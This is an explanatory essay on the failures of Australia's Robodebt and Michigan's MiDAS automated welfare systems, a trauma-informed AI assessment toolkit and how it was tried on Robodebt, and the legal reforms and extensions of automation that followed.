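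Valerie Braithwaite, a scholar of regulation at the Australian National University, was more concerned with how the government behaved once the faults were known. In *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt*, Braithwaite (2020) applied the word "integrity" to government, whereas departments use it to mean that nobody cheats the system. She gave integrity three parts: coherence between different arms of government, soundness of purpose and conduct, and responsiveness to the public. As an example of incoherence, she pointed out that Centrelink had hired a debt collector whose parent company the consumer regulator was suing over coercive collection tactics.

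Braithwaite fears that frightened recipients would avoid the authorities and take undeclared work, which would damage the tax system too. She bases this on earlier research into taxpayers and has no data showing that Robodebt had this effect. Like Sleep and Redden, she thinks ideology and the budget were probably both involved, and that the stigma of welfare helped the government escape scrutiny. But she considers the recovery of overpayments a proper task that officials should carry out lawfully and respectfully. Her account is strongest on why Robodebt lasted so long. In Michigan, the director acted on staff warnings within two years of the system's launch, whereas Australian officials dismissed similar warnings and Robodebt ran for years.

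Moynihan's explanation, which he calls "clawback logic", is narrower than austerity. He argues that when reclaiming money becomes the purpose of automation at the expense of other values, the agency neglects accuracy and fairness. This fits both systems and also explains why other automation in the same welfare state can help people. His example is Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, where automatic renewal spares recipients paperwork.

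### What two failures can prove

Sleep and Redden chose two systems that had already failed, which is useful for tracing how harm came about. Both governments averaged wages, treated a failure to respond as an admission and collected money before anyone had properly checked the claim. These similarities are informative because the two governments worked under different laws. The two cases also show that this kind of harm does not require machine learning.

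The comparison with Michigan cannot show that austerity caused the failures. If every government under financial pressure automates its welfare checks and only a few of the systems fail, austerity is present in both the failures and the successes. A test would need automated systems that worked under similar pressure and systems that failed without it. Carney describes one project that was stopped in time, a chatbot called Nadia that Australia's disability insurance agency abandoned at the pilot stage because a single wrong decision could disrupt a client's life.

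A wider comparison, *AI, public governance and the cult of innovation*, covers MiDAS and Robodebt along with Britain's Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of branch managers. The managers were not welfare claimants, so this kind of injustice can occur without suspicion of people on benefits. The chapter, which is also a history of failures, puts more weight on governments adopting technology without adequate scrutiny, at the urging of companies and consultants.

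Michigan's review figures come closest to separating the effects of policy and automation. Staff and software applied the same rules, yet the agency later reversed 44 per cent of the findings that involved staff and 85 per cent of those the computer made alone. The rules therefore seem to have been bad enough to produce thousands of unsupported accusations even with people involved, and removing people appears to have made matters worse. How much worse is uncertain, because the cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the rest, perhaps by including stronger evidence of fraud.

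## The trauma-informed checklist and its trial on Robodebt

The politics of care that Sleep proposed with Redden would change what welfare agencies are for. Sleep has also helped write a list of questions for agencies to answer about any service they automate, which they could use without first changing their aims. *Building a trauma-informed algorithmic assessment toolkit* (Maitra, Sleep and colleagues, 2024), a 149-page report, presents the list. Sleep wrote the report with Suvradip Maitra, a lawyer who researches the ethics of AI; Suzanna Fay, a criminologist; and Paul Henman, who led the project. A service is trauma-informed if its designers assume that some users have lived through trauma and that the service could cause or revive it.

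### How the toolkit works

The team began with the principles of trauma-informed care and with cases where AI had caused harm, then held design workshops with service providers. The team says it designed the toolkit with professionals rather than with the people they serve. This is a weakness, since Sleep's counter-mapping had started from the standpoint of people subject to automated decisions.

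The toolkit has 100 prompt questions grouped under five principles, according to ADM+S's *Novel algorithmic assessment toolkit to guide the development of AI systems* (2024). The University of Queensland's flyer *Trauma Informed AI Assessment Toolkit* defines each principle. "Empowerment and choice" means that users have real control, and "collaboration" means that they take part in designing, delivering and evaluating the service. "Trust and transparency" requires clear information about how and why a system operates. "Safety" covers physical, emotional and psychological harm. "Intersectionality" means considering how a person's several identities, such as being both disabled and Indigenous, affect their experience of trauma and recovery.

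Instead of answering all 100 questions, users can choose a short assessment of ten questions, one focused on domains or one focused on technology. Henman, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit*, turned the toolkit into an online tool that organisations can use at any stage from the first idea to a review of a working system. Staff discuss how a system affects the people who use the service, then write a plan to improve the system. The toolkit is not intended as a pass-or-fail test.

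### Accuracy, bias and harm

Sleep presented the toolkit at a conference of programme evaluators in September 2024. Her slides, *Introducing a trauma informed assessment tool for evaluators of AI*, placed its five principles beside five familiar from other AI assessments: bias, fairness, explainability, trustworthiness and accuracy. She labelled her list "needs and strengths based" and the other "deficit based". These terms come from social work, where a deficit-based approach looks for what is wrong and a strengths-based one begins with what people need and can do.

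Sleep and eight other researchers develop the contrast and cite her talk in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry into Public Sector AI Use* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino et al., 2024), a submission to a federal parliamentary inquiry. They argue that removing bias from data does not necessarily make a system safer. Someone who must deal with an automated system or become homeless has no real choice, however fairly the system treats everyone. They also describe how trauma can affect a person's dealings with officials years later. One person may become angry and lose access to a service, and another may shut down and fail to send documents in time. Under Robodebt, missing that deadline could have been enough to create a debt.

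An agency would still need to check whether its debts are accurate, as well as whether people can get help with them. An auditor who compared a sample of Robodebt's figures with payslips would have found the false debts quickly. But accurate figures would not have helped a frightened person who really had been overpaid and could not reach anyone to arrange repayment.

### Four questions put to Robodebt

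The team tried the toolkit on three systems that were already notorious: Robodebt, which applied fixed rules; the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive statistical model that an American county uses to score reports of possible child mistreatment; and Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association. The association took Tessa offline after advocates reported that it was giving harmful weight-loss advice. ADM+S reports that the toolkit pilots were successful.

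The team has quoted four of the questions in its public writing. The answers below are illustrations based on the evidence about Robodebt, not the team's own assessment.

**"Are service users aware that an algorithmic system is used?"** Many were not at first. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that any interested Australian could have known by March 2018 that Robodebt was automated, but the details of its method stayed secret even from the lawyers who challenged it in court. An official could therefore have answered yes in 2018 even though recipients still could not check the calculation.

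**"Can the service user choose to interact with a human?"** The designers had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letter, so an honest answer would have put that decision on record. Even a yes would not have guaranteed that service users got help, as the #NotMyDebt writer's five fruitless calls suggest.

**Is the system co-designed with users?** Robodebt was not. Carney points out that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption that recipients earned a steady income, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Users involved in the design would have had a stronger reason than officials to insist that someone look at those data.

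**Can users opt out?** They could not. An opt-out would have had to send the case to an officer, who would check it the old way by asking the employer for pay records. If people could have skipped the check entirely, everyone who had been overpaid would have done so. But if many people had chosen the manual check, most of the expected savings would have disappeared, so the department had a strong reason not to offer it.

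None of the four questions covers whether the calculation is lawful. Centrelink could have told people about the software, staffed a phone line and consulted users, and still averaged the incomes of those who did not reply.

### Sleep's advice to services and to Parliament

In February 2025, Sleep and her three co-authors presented the toolkit to a wider audience in The Conversation. Their article, *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025), does not discuss Robodebt. It begins with a child protection worker in Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft documents. The generated text described a doll used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy", and the state's information commissioner then banned generative AI from child protection work.

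The article advises providers to evaluate an AI system before using it, to keep evaluating it afterwards, and to consider whether its risks outweigh its benefits. It does not call for services to avoid AI altogether. Whether users can opt out is one of the questions providers should ask themselves, rather than an absolute rule. Consent can be hard to rely on. In one of the article's examples, a Canadian homeless shelter stopped using facial recognition partly because people who were mentally unwell or intoxicated could not easily give informed consent.

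The advice to Parliament was firmer, although not every author endorses every point in the submission. Weatherall and colleagues supported mandatory guardrails for AI, including testing, risk management and transparency. They also supported a coordinating body that could impose and monitor requirements across the federal government. They complained that the government already had too many frameworks, many of them optional or weak, and that its standards for itself were weaker than the voluntary ones drafted for private companies. They wanted rules to cover automation in general, because Robodebt had caused great harm without AI.

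They were also concerned because their research in New South Wales had found that many systems in which a person makes the final decision could technically run without one. An agency could remove that person without buying new software, and even senior public servants might not notice. A checklist completed at launch could then describe safeguards that no longer existed, so the advice to keep evaluating matters. Campbell (2025) reports in *ADM+S Submission cited in new Parliament report* that the parliamentary committee cited the submission throughout its report.

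### Could a checklist have stopped Robodebt?

The trial on Robodebt cannot settle this question because everyone involved knew how the scheme had ended, and hindsight makes the right questions easier to choose and to answer. A better test would include systems that worked well and assessors who did not know the outcomes. Suppose they examined ten systems that later caused serious harm and ten that did not. If they flagged all ten harmful systems but also nine of the others, the toolkit would have caught every failure but given an agency almost no help in deciding which systems to stop.

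A second possible difficulty is that the checklist is voluntary. Officials who went ahead with Robodebt despite their own lawyers' objections could also have skipped it or answered it misleadingly. The toolkit adds to the optional guidance that Sleep and her fellow signatories criticised in their submission.

The team wrote the toolkit mainly for social service organisations that want to avoid harming people, many of which lack the technical knowledge to see where harm might come from. A charity considering a chatbot, for example, may not have thought about what it would say to someone with an eating disorder. Written answers to the toolkit's questions also leave a record, which makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody raised a problem. Under Robodebt, records of the legal doubts did not stop the scheme, though they helped the Royal Commission establish responsibility years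 later. Sleep does not rely on voluntary checks alone, since the submission she signed also asks for binding rules.

There is still little evidence of how the toolkit works in real organisations. In February 2025 the authors wrote that organisations were about to pilot the online version. In its flyer, the University of Queensland invites organisations to try the toolkit alone or with the research team's help, but it reports no results. *Paper, pixels, and play*, a conference paper from June 2026, compares versions of the toolkit on paper, on screen and as a game. According to its abstract, the findings cover how each format affected participation and the kind of discussion people had. These findings are useful for the designers, but they don't show whether any organisation changed a service or whether the people using it were harmed less.

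### Carney's test of the legal reforms

Carney asked how the law would respond if an agency built another bad system anyway. In a 2026 article, he imagined one scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, and another built on more sophisticated AI. He then examined how the reforms made since the Royal Commission would apply to each.

| Carney's test | What has changed | What could still go wrong |
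|---|---|---|
| Would people discover the automation? | Departments must publish statements about their use of it, and a new privacy duty begins on 10 December 2026 | The duty covers the use of automation, not how it works, and Cabinet documents stay secret |
| Could they have a decision reviewed? | A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in 2024 | Few people appeal, so most errors never reach the tribunal |
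| Would one successful appeal help others? | The tribunal can publish important rulings and refer wider problems to ministers, departments and a review council | Departments must report what they have done within three months, but nothing guarantees a remedy |
| Would the government fix the scheme? | Agencies have a duty to assist the Ombudsman, who has greater access to their records | Software can do great damage before anyone acts |

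The third row deals with the government's failure to appeal, which kept about 210 tribunal rulings against Robodebt out of public view. Publication now depends on how the tribunal uses its powers. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 social security decisions by the end of July.

Two cases support Carney's worry about speed. In the first, Carney reports, Centrelink's computers misapplied the rules for earnings that straddled two payment fortnights, which produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. The new tribunal referred the problem to the review council, which declined to hold an inquiry. The government eventually dealt with it through retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme. Because each error was small, a regulator who sorted systems by risk might have rated this one low. Carney therefore wants rules based on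 the harm people suffer, which is close to the thinking behind the toolkit.

The second case concerned unemployment payments. In April 2022 Parliament changed the law to let officials decide whether to cancel a payment when someone missed a requirement, but the department's software went on cancelling payments automatically. The Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the department had taken ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. This happened partly during and after the Royal Commission, when officials had good reason to watch for unlawful automation.

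Carney also doubts co-design, which he had called for in 2023 and which the toolkit promotes. He argues that a government will not publicise a large savings measure before the budget, so consultation usually begins after ministers have decided and can become a way of getting users to approve a finished plan. He proposes that agencies launch such schemes as trials and change them in response to what users report, even if the savings shrink. He also draws on the political scientist Jacob Priergaard, who found that the department delivering welfare could not change benefit policy. When the budget required savings, it could offer little except cheaper service and stricter compliance, and a checklist does not remove that pressure.

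Carney's preferred remedy is a regulator with enforcement powers that can detect harm without waiting for complaints. In November 2024 the government published a consultation paper on the legal framework that the Royal Commission had recommended, but the paper did not cover enforcement. After the 2025 election, the government abandoned its plan for a separate AI law. In July 2026 it promised that the Attorney-General would lead the development of a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. Carney found too little detail in the promise to be optimistic.

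### Disability and aged care

The government has extended automation to other kinds of support. Davy reports in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that since November 2025 a rules-based algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has decided how much home-care funding older Australians receive. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after a needs assessment.

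UNSW's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* warns that people with complex or fluctuating disabilities are the most likely to lose support under automated NDIS assessments. Robodebt also worked badly for people whose circumstances changed between fortnights. The warning is a prediction, however, and a standard assessment could reduce delays for some applicants.

New provisions in the NDIS legislation allow computers to take specific administrative actions. The government says the provisions preserve the role of human decision-makers and the right to review, and that people must receive a notice when a computer program made the decision. Carney calls this intention promising, but adds that a notice is useful only if the person can understand it and learn enough from it to challenge a mistake.
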